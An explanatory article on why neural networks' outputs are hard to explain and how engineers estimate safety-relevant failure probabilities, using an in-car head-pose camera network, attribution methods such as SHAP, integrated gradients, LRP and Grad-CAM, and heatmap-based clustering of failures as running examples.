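# Explaining a neural network's output and estimating the probability of safety-relevant failures

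## What counts as a failure, and why a network's reasons are hard to inspect

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. Engineers use neural networks in car cameras, aircraft warning systems and tools for reading medical images, and language models are neural networks too. Because nobody writes down the rules by which a network turns an input into an output, it is harder than in ordinary software to find out why the network gave a particular output and to estimate how often it will give a dangerous one. Research on explainability (or interpretability) deals with the first problem, and reliability engineering, a field much older than neural networks, deals with the second.

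IEE, a Luxembourg supplier of in-car sensors, has been developing a camera system that estimates which way a driver's head is facing, as a building block for drowsiness warnings. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) studied the system's neural network in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. The network takes a cropped grey image of the head, a grid of brightness values, and assigns it one of nine poses, such as straight, turned left, turned bottom-right or reclined.

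Between image and pose lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. In symbols:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the nonlinear function. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer has nine units, one for each pose. The system reports the pose whose unit has the highest value. Without the nonlinear functions, each output would be a single weighted sum of pixels, which is far too crude for faces in changing light. The head-pose network follows the design of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that originally had about 60 million weights. In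 training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct poses for thousands of labelled images and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Fahmy and colleagues trained the network on 16,013 simulated images of six computer-generated faces, and it classified 94% of them correctly. It classified 44% of 2,825 images of a seventh face correctly. In a later study, *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (2022), Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues added 476 photographs of one person to the simulated training images and tested on 500 photographs of another. Accuracy again fell, from about 95% on the training images to 52% on the new person.

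The network got the pose wrong on 1,580 images of the seventh face alone. Somebody has to work out what those images have in common and whether the camera will capture similar images of real drivers.

### Failures, hazards and triggering conditions

A failure is an output that breaks a stated safety requirement, whether or not any harm follows. For the head-pose network, the requirement can simply be that the reported pose matches the true pose. Where the output is a measurement, engineers also need a tolerance. A related IEE network locates 27 landmarks on the face, and Fahmy and colleagues accept its output only if the average landmark error is less than 4 pixels, a threshold IEE's engineers supplied. A looser threshold would have given a lower failure rate for the same network, so a failure probability means little unless the requirement is stated.

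A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car that gives no warning while its driver nods off. Many failures don't create a hazard. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses an aircraft braking system in which a network detects "No Entry" signs on the airfield. The system confirms a sign once it has enough detections within twelve consecutive images, and the pilot also watches for signs. Missing a sign in one image is a failure of the network but does no damage, while enough misses within the twelve can suppress the alert. Terms differ between industries, which causes some confusion. In aviation, a "failure condition" is a condition of the whole aircraft, which Pai treats as synonymous with "hazard" in other fields.

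Road-vehicle standards also sort hazards by where they come from. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in performance. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a loose camera cable. A network has a functional insufficiency if it outputs "straight" for a head turned far to the left even though the cable, the chip and the code all work as built. Checking the hardware won't reveal this kind of problem.

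A functional insufficiency has no effect until an input exposes it. A triggering condition is a describable property of inputs, such as low light, under which failures become much more likely. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy for automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the general sequence, in which a triggering condition combines with a functional insufficiency or a foreseeable misuse, and the vehicle does something its designers did not intend.

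For the driver camera, Fahmy and colleagues suggest a head turned by more than 60 degrees with the light at an angle above 45 degrees, so that both eyes are barely visible and in shadow. The definition requires a condition to be describable, so a folder of failing images is not enough. If the network fails on a head turned 43 degrees, engineers want to know whether it generally fails on heads turned more than 40 degrees, because only a general condition can guide a redesign or have its occurrences on the road counted.

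### The failure probability as an integral

How often a network fails depends on what people put in front of it. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. For the driver camera it would say how often drivers turn their heads and how far, in what light, with what faces, glasses and hats. Write p(x) for the probability density of input x under this profile, and I(x) for a failure indicator that equals 1 if the network fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability, the chance that the next input met in use leads to a failure, is then

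P(failure) = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

The integral runs over all possible inputs and adds up the probability of those on which the network fails. When inputs are discrete, a sum replaces it. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the sum and equates it with the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The formula also applies beyond neural networks. *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach* (2023) writes it for any system whose failures can be marked by a score g that falls below zero when the system fails. Such a score is useful because it also shows how close a harmless input came to causing a failure.

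It may seem odd to speak of probability at all, since a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. Show it the same image twice and the same pose comes out twice. Pai concludes that its failures are systematic: an input that produces a wrong output today will produce it every time. All the chance lies in which input arrives next. (Language models that pick their words partly at random are an exception. For them I(x) becomes a number between 0 and 1, the chance of a failure on that input.)

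The dependence on the profile is stronger than it looks. Take an invented network that fails on 2% of images when the head is within 50 degrees of straight and on 60% when it is further round. If 1% of images in use show a head beyond 50 degrees, the failure probability is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 2.6%. Put the same camera in a delivery van whose driver spends a fifth of the time looking over a shoulder and the figure becomes 13.6%. Not one weight has changed. (Splitting the integral by condition, as this sum does, is also the way to combine several explained conditions into one estimate.)

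Test accuracy equals one minus the failure probability only if the test images follow the operational profile, and they often don't. The 44% on the seventh face applies to a simulator's mix of head angles and lamp positions, with one face. The bias can also make a network look better than it is. Fahmy and colleagues describe a simulator of eye images, used for a related IEE network, that spreads the horizontal head angle evenly between 160 and 220 degrees. Very few of its images are at the two extremes, where one eye is barely visible and the estimate may be poor. A test set from this simulator can suggest that the network is very accurate on average while providing almost no evidence about how it performs when a driver's head is fully turned.

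### Why the reasons are hard to read

The makers of a trained network can print every weight and record every activation for any image, but these numbers do not correspond to anything an engineer would want to check.

A network's reasons are hard to inspect partly because its behaviour comes from training. In conventional avionics, engineers write requirements as "shall" statements and trace each one to the code that implements it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, from two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, observe that with machine learning the intended behaviour emerges from training and the weights are not human-interpretable, so engineers cannot trace the requirements to their implementation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues make the broader point that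 developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Those mechanisms can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which works on fishing photographs. They also cite a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood that solution only in retrospect. An engineer who guesses at a network's reasons by thinking about how a person would do the task can be badly wrong, even when the network's answers are right.

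Someone checking whether the head-pose network uses the driver's eyes usually can't do so by watching a single unit, because networks rarely store a concept such as "eye" in one unit. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, addresses this problem in networks that detect objects for automated driving. A safety requirement for these networks may rest on everyday knowledge such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", but the networks output only a few object classes. Her method attaches a small linear model to the outputs of one layer and trains it on a few labelled images to mark where the eyes are. The weights of that model form a vector over the layer's outputs, which serves as the network's representation of "eye". The concept is spread over many units, and finding it requires labelled examples and a guess that "eye" is worth looking for.

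Conversely, a single unit typically takes part in many concepts. A unit that responds to hair at the side of a face might respond just as strongly to a headrest or a patch of shadow, so we can't tell from its activation alone which of them was in the image. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call it naive to split a network into its neurons or layers and expect those to be the meaningful parts.

When software engineers do not fully understand a piece of code, they can still measure how much of it their tests have run. A branch that no test has reached suggests that a test or a requirement is missing. This measure is uninformative for a neural network because every input passes through nearly all of the arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% structural coverage.

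Researchers tried to make the idea work for neural networks with neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, which measures the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold at least once during testing. It was nearly as easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two test inputs achieved full neuron coverage of a small handwritten-digit classifier. More elaborate measures followed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven of the coverage measures then in use with the faults that test sets revealed in image networks, and found that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

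The newer measures also have problems. NLC, one of the leading ones, drops the threshold and measures how widely activations vary across the test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a unit activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, Kim and colleagues saw differences of up to 10.42%. The measure also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

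*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model inputs altered to cause errors with inputs that only contained noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage, which suggests that coverage rises because an input is new and hardly at all because the network gets it wrong. Coverage measures were better at gauging how varied a test set is, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. This is useful, but much more limited than the role coverage plays in testing ordinary code.

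Even when a network's behaviour is simple to state, it can be hard to explain. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) imagines generating random mathematics problems from a simple distribution and giving them to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model. The model solves a high share of them. Researchers can measure that share by running the model, but they cannot predict it by analysing how the model works. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a group that looks for explanations from which such predictions would follow, contrasts this with mathematics and physics. For example, one can count how often a random number is prime, but one can also derive the answer (about 1 in 14 for numbers near a million), and the two results agree. He expects that networks differ from such cases only in complexity and that explanations exist. Until someone finds them, he argues, nobody can tell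 which shifts in the inputs would make a network fail.

### What a clean test run leaves open

When the acceptable failure rate is not very low, it is often enough to estimate a network's failure probability by testing it on many inputs, without examining how it works internally. A sceptic could reasonably argue that such testing is all anyone needs, even for stricter targets.

Suppose engineers draw 10,000 inputs independently from the operational profile and the network fails on none of them. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0003. Any larger p would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.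 *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a work on drug safety, traces discussion of the rule in medicine to 1975 and stresses that a side effect nobody saw in a trial may still exist. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies this style of testing to classifiers, using a binomial distribution for the number of failures.

A driver camera that fails on three in 10,000 inputs and processes one new input a second would still fail about once an hour. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests, and some safety targets are many factors of ten lower.

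The independence assumption is also easy to violate without noticing. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames are about five and a half minutes of video, probably of one driver in one kind of light, so 10,000 frames without a failure provide far fewer than 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, the 500 test images in Fahmy and colleagues' 2022 study provide a sample of only one person for judging how the network copes with new people.

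Even a perfectly independent sample does not show what would cause a failure. Suppose a triggering condition, such as low sun through the left window, occurs once in 10,000 inputs and makes the network fail every time. The chance that 10,000 tests miss it is 0.9999^10,000, about 37%. The engineers would then report a correct upper bound without knowing that low sun defeats the camera. They also could not predict how the car would perform somewhere with more low sun, because the bound holds only for the profile from which they drew the tests. Fahmy and colleagues point out that the earlier edition of ISO 21448 let engineers set a quantitative accuracy target but stated that meeting it was not sufficient, since they remained liable for hazardous scenarios missing from the test set.

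Engineers need two steps to get from observed failures to a probability. First, they take failures such as the 1,580 wrong poses, work out which parts of the image and which computations in the network produced them, and state the result as a triggering condition. Second, they estimate how often drivers will meet that condition, which is its exposure, and how often the network fails when they do. A mistake in the first step carries into the second. If shadow was the real cause, and turned heads merely happened to be in shadow in the test images, then even a careful count of turned heads on the road will give the probability of the wrong event.

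## Tracing an output to parts of the input

An engineer who wants to know whether shadow or head angle made the head-pose network fail can take one image the network got wrong and check which pixels the output depended on. An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one output. Software usually shows these scores as colours over the image, in what is called a heatmap or saliency map.

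Measuring a pixel's contribution requires comparing the image with a version that lacks the pixel. But a pixel can't simply be removed, because the network needs a brightness value at every position in the grid. Each attribution method makes an assumption to work around this, and much of the difference between methods comes from that assumption. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main families of methods and concludes that none is free of such assumptions.

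In the formulas below, f(x) is the output under study, usually the score of one class. For a failure, the engineer has to choose whether to explain the score of the class the network reported or that of the class it should have reported. If the network reported "straight" when the correct class was "turned left", the pixels that raised the score for "straight" may not be the ones that lowered the score for "turned left".

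### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient,

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the output changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter. A computer works it out from the weights and one image, with the same backward calculation that training uses to find the effect of each weight. The gradient needs no assumption about missing features because it describes only tiny changes. One common variant, gradient times input, is xᵢgᵢ. In a purely linear network this equals the effect of setting the pixel to zero. Another, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

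The effect of a tiny change to a feature may not show how much that feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output even though it is the only feature.

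Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For images, the baseline is typically all black. The computer fades the image in from black in 20 to 300 steps. For each pixel, it averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

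A black baseline treats black pixels as missing, which is awkward for a driver camera. Where the image is black, xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero, so the attribution is zero too, however strongly the network reacts to darkness there. An engineer who suspects that a shadow affected the output would find the darkest part of the shadow unmarked.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method, SHAP, on a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a group's earnings among its members. Take the features in some order, add them to the input one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

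φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley values sum to the output minus a base value, which is the expected output when no feature is known.

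SHAP needs a network that can be run many times and a set of background examples to fill in for missing features, but it doesn't need the network's weights. The exact calculation is slow because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, so practical versions sample the subsets or treat whole patches of an image as single features. Kernel SHAP, one such version, computes Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. LIME, an older method, also fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, but its designers chose the weights for those copies by rule of thumb, and its scores generally differ from Shapley values.

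The formula does not specify v(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the features in S, then simplify by drawing the missing features as if they were independent of the ones present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give the same result only when the features are independent. In driver-camera images they are not, because a shadowed cheek often occurs with a turned head. The simplified version combines the shadow from one image with a frontal face from another, so the scores reflect the network's response to images the camera will never take. The full version avoids such images, but it can credit a feature the network never uses if that feature tends to occur with one it does use. SHAP alone therefore can't determine whether shadow or head angle caused a failure.

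SHAP and integrated gradients can also disagree even when they use the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the input that sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

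### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it down through the network, one layer at a time. If unit k in one layer has relevance Rₖ, each unit j in the layer below receives a share in proportion to what it fed into k:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight between j and k. This is the basic rule, and practitioners use variants for different kinds of layer. The method requires one input, all the weights and all the activations. Its assumption about missing features is implicit. Lundberg and Lee point out that LRP amounts to comparing every unit with a reference activation of zero.

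Fahmy and colleagues chose LRP for the driver camera. LRP scores the relevance of inner-layer units as well as pixels, and it works on their landmark network, which has no classes. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks whose outputs agree on every input. That might be useful to someone studying how a network computes, but it is a drawback for estimating a failure probability, because the two networks fail on the same inputs.

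Grad-CAM works near the end of a convolutional network, a type of image network in which small filters slide across the picture. Each filter k in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of activations, Aᵏ, that marks where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

wₖ = average over positions of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

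heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ wₖAᵏ )

Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, which roughly estimates how the output would change if those activations fell to zero, without removing any pixels. The ReLU then discards everything that counts against the class, and the software enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM maps often sit neatly on the object, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which develops a sharper version of the method, warns against treating this as a sign of quality. The network may have relied on the surroundings, in which case a map that lands outside the object can be correct. A faithful explanation matches what the network computed, and a human's outline of the object, such as a driver's face, is not evidence of that.

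### Two networks with the same attribution

Suppose a warning system has two binary inputs. The first is 1 when there is glare on the lens, the second when there is a raindrop on it, and in neither case should the system raise an alarm. Consider two small networks for the job:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Network A outputs 1, a false alarm, only when glare and a raindrop occur together. Network B outputs 1 when either occurs. Both raise a false alarm at (1,1), where glare and a raindrop are both present. An engineer uses each method to explain the alarm, with (0,0) as the baseline if the method needs one.

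| Method | Missing feature | Scores in A | Scores in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no assumption | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | set to 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | set to 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LRP, basic rule | activation of 0 | 1 and 1 (constant: −1) | 0 and 0 (constant: 1) |

Grad-CAM does not apply, as there is no convolutional layer.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the diagonal path from (0,0) to (1,1). Network A's output rises only on the second half of this path and B's only on the first half, so each input's average gradient is 0.5 in both networks. Shapley values average each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from 0 to 1. In A, whichever input is changed second raises the output from 0 to 1, and in B it is whichever is changed first. Each input is first in one order and second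 in the other, so it gets 0.5 in both networks.

Suppose each input is independently 1 with probability 0.01. Network A then raises a false alarm with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Network B has identical attributions but raises a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which is 199 times as high.

The gradient distinguishes the two networks, but its value of zero for B is misleading. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo use the same "either input" function to show why. When either x₁ or x₂ is fixed at 1, the other seems not to matter, so one concludes that neither does. A network that raised an alarm on every input would also have a gradient of zero.

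When SHAP's background examples are drawn from the operational profile instead of set to zero, the score for each input is still almost the same in A (0.49995) and B (0.49005). The base values are 0.0001 in A and 0.0199 in B, which are exactly the two failure probabilities. The software gets a base value by averaging the network's output over the background examples, which is ordinary testing and does not use the input scores.

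What does settle the matter is running each network once more, at (1,0). A stays silent and B raises an alarm.

### The impossibility theorem

Two hand-made networks might be a curiosity. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. (Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.)

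They treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the network behaves when feature j changes a little around the input x, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem is

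specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so no rule for reading the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof relies on the fact that a complete attribution must account for the whole difference between the output at x and the average output over the baseline, which may be far from x. Changing the function somewhere between x and the baseline can therefore give feature j any score without changing the network's behaviour near x. As a result, feature j can have the same score in two networks that behave in opposite ways near x.

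The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy the last condition. Sarpong and Commey later overstate the result by citing it as proof that attribution methods must disagree. The theorem limits what a user can infer from a score, and would do so even if all complete and linear methods agreed.

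Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether training produces such networks in practice, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and measured how the output changed when they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature mattered at all. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method performed at about chance level.

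They recommend testing the network directly by changing the feature many times and comparing the outputs. For a group of ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect the network's sensitivity to those pixels with over 90% probability and no false positives. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is feasible for ten pixels but not for a whole image, and somebody has to choose which pixels to test.

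### Tests that scramble the network or remove pixels

Researchers noticed early that a heatmap could look convincing even if it didn't depend on what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, starting at the output layer and working down. This erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that depends on learning should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, produced practically the same maps throughout.

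With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, although the correlation between the signed scores and the original ones dropped to about zero almost immediately. The formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map can resemble the image even when the gradients are noise. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. The maps for a handwritten zero still traced the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

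These checks can rule out a method but can't confirm that one works, and whether a method fails depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed.

A more direct test is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how the output changes. In this deletion test, the class score should fall quickly if the heatmap is faithful. The insertion test instead adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image, which should make the score rise quickly. Both tests face the old problem of choosing what value to give a missing pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier. The ranking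 of the methods changed depending on whether the removed pixels were replaced with black, the mean colour, noise or another filler.

A test that replaces pixels with black favours methods that already use black as their baseline. In a linear network, for example, replacing pixel i with zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input puts the pixels in the ideal order, and integrated gradients is optimal too. Adding random noise instead changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, so the plain gradient gives the best order. Picard and colleagues prove both results.

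The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but because of a flaw in the test. Networks reached 80% of the score on images unlike any in their training data, and a method could score well by making the image look normal again in few steps. None of the fillers Picard and colleagues examined removed the information in a region while keeping the image realistic. They propose generating a filler for each network, which improves the trade-off between these two goals.

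Another approach is to remove the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images, train a new network and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network is trained on altered images, they are no longer outside its training distribution. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites earlier findings that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in this test. For safety work, the drawback is that the test evaluates the retrained network instead of the deployed one.

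After choosing the filler, testers still have to decide what counts as success. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three established criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the highlighted features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those features are removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order.

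In the two warning networks, scores of 0.5 for each input imply that removing one input will lower the output by 0.5. The output actually falls by 1 in A and by 0 in B, so the squared gap is 0.25 in both, and infidelity does not distinguish them. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. In A, the explanation "glare caused the alarm" is fully comprehensive but not at all sufficient, because removing the glare stops the alarm but glare alone does not set it off. In B, glare alone sets off the alarm but removing it does not stop the alarm, so the same explanation is fully sufficient but not at all comprehensive.

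Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Sufficiency is better suited to estimating a failure probability, because an engineer who counts how often glare occurs on the road needs to know whether glare alone makes the network fail. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an engineer looking for a repair.

### Disagreement and agreement between methods

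Many practitioners deal with these uncertainties by comparing several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always compared methods, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of their top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both scored large patches (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. When asked how they resolve such conflicts, most practitioners named a favourite method or some other arbitrary rule, or had no answer.

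Attribution methods can still disagree about which features matter most. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a credit risk model and found that the two methods' top ten lists shared eight features but ranked them differently. LIME's most important feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right, because they may share an assumption. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a tool that rewrites one layer's activations as a long list of features, trained a small classifier on those features to recognise positive and negative film reviews, and attributed the classifier's output to 116 of the features. SHAP, integrated gradients and a gradient-times-input method agreed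 moderately to strongly, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The researchers then changed each feature and measured how far the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. The attributions had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of that effect and no detectable correlation with its direction.

Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the attributions explain the small classifier while the interventions act on the language model. A second experiment is harder to dismiss. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the affected features well above chance (0.79, where 0.5 is guessing). When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.52, so the attributions were of almost no help. This matters because many failures come from something absent, such as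 an eye hidden behind a turned head.

### Spotting an irrelevant cue

Attributions can still be useful. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews explanation methods for automated vehicles and argues that they help developers inspect, debug and audit their models. These tasks are less demanding than predicting behaviour, because the developer needs a hint about where to look and can tolerate some wrong hints.

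The best-known case comes from Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM in 2017. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well in validation but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%.

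In this case, the heatmaps only suggested a cue, and counting the pictures and retraining the network confirmed it. The heatmaps would not have given a failure probability either, because that also depends on how many long-haired doctors appear in the pictures the network processes in use.

A heatmap that shows nothing suspicious deserves much less trust than one that does. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a score of zero does not mean the network ignores a feature. For example, a black shadow measured against a black baseline scores zero even if the network relies on it. A person also has to notice when many heatmaps highlight the same thing. Engineers can easily miss a cause when they have 1,580 wrong head poses to go through, so Fahmy and colleagues first use an algorithm to group the heatmaps by similarity.

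## Grouping failures to find the conditions that trigger them

A heatmap describes one image, but a safety analysis needs statements about classes of images, such as "the network fails when the driver looks far to the right". Fahmy and colleagues built HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), which sorts the failing images into groups so that an engineer can open a few from each group and try to name what they have in common.

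HUDD groups images that a network got wrong according to which internal units the network relied on. The reasoning is that two errors involving the same units probably have the same cause. Fahmy and colleagues call the groups root cause clusters, although the software only establishes that the network processed the images in similar ways, not that the errors share a cause.

### Clustering by relevance

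HUDD applies layer-wise relevance propagation to every failing image and records the relevance of each unit in each internal layer. Inner layers suit the purpose better than pixels because they tend to filter out details such as the background. HUDD then rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and computes the distance between images a and b as

d(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (Hᵢ(a) − Hᵢ(b))² )

where Hᵢ(a) is the rescaled relevance of unit i for image a. In one layer of the head-pose network, the sum runs over 43,264 units.

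Every image starts as its own cluster. At each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To choose the number of clusters, HUDD measures the average distance between images in the same cluster, weighted by cluster size, and finds the point after which adding more clusters barely reduces it. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest weighted distance. Each distance is a sum over units, so this comparison favors layers with few units, whether or not their clusters are more meaningful.

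HUDD grouped the 1,580 wrong head poses into 17 clusters. An engineer who opens five images from each cluster looks at 85 images, about 5% of the total. Fahmy and colleagues also applied HUDD to an IEE network that assigns the direction of a driver's gaze to one of eight classes. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze angle was close to the boundary between two classes. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. The network had given these eyes various wrong directions, so sorting the errors by output would have split them across several groups.

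To check the clusters more systematically, the researchers used the simulator's record of the parameters that produced each image. They listed parameter values at which they expected failures, such as angles on the boundary between two poses or at the edge of the range. A cluster passed if one of these parameters varied less than half as much within the cluster as across all failing images, and its average in the cluster was close to a listed value. In total, 15 of 17 clusters passed for head pose, 13 of 15 for gaze, and 8 of 14 for a network that detects closed eyes.

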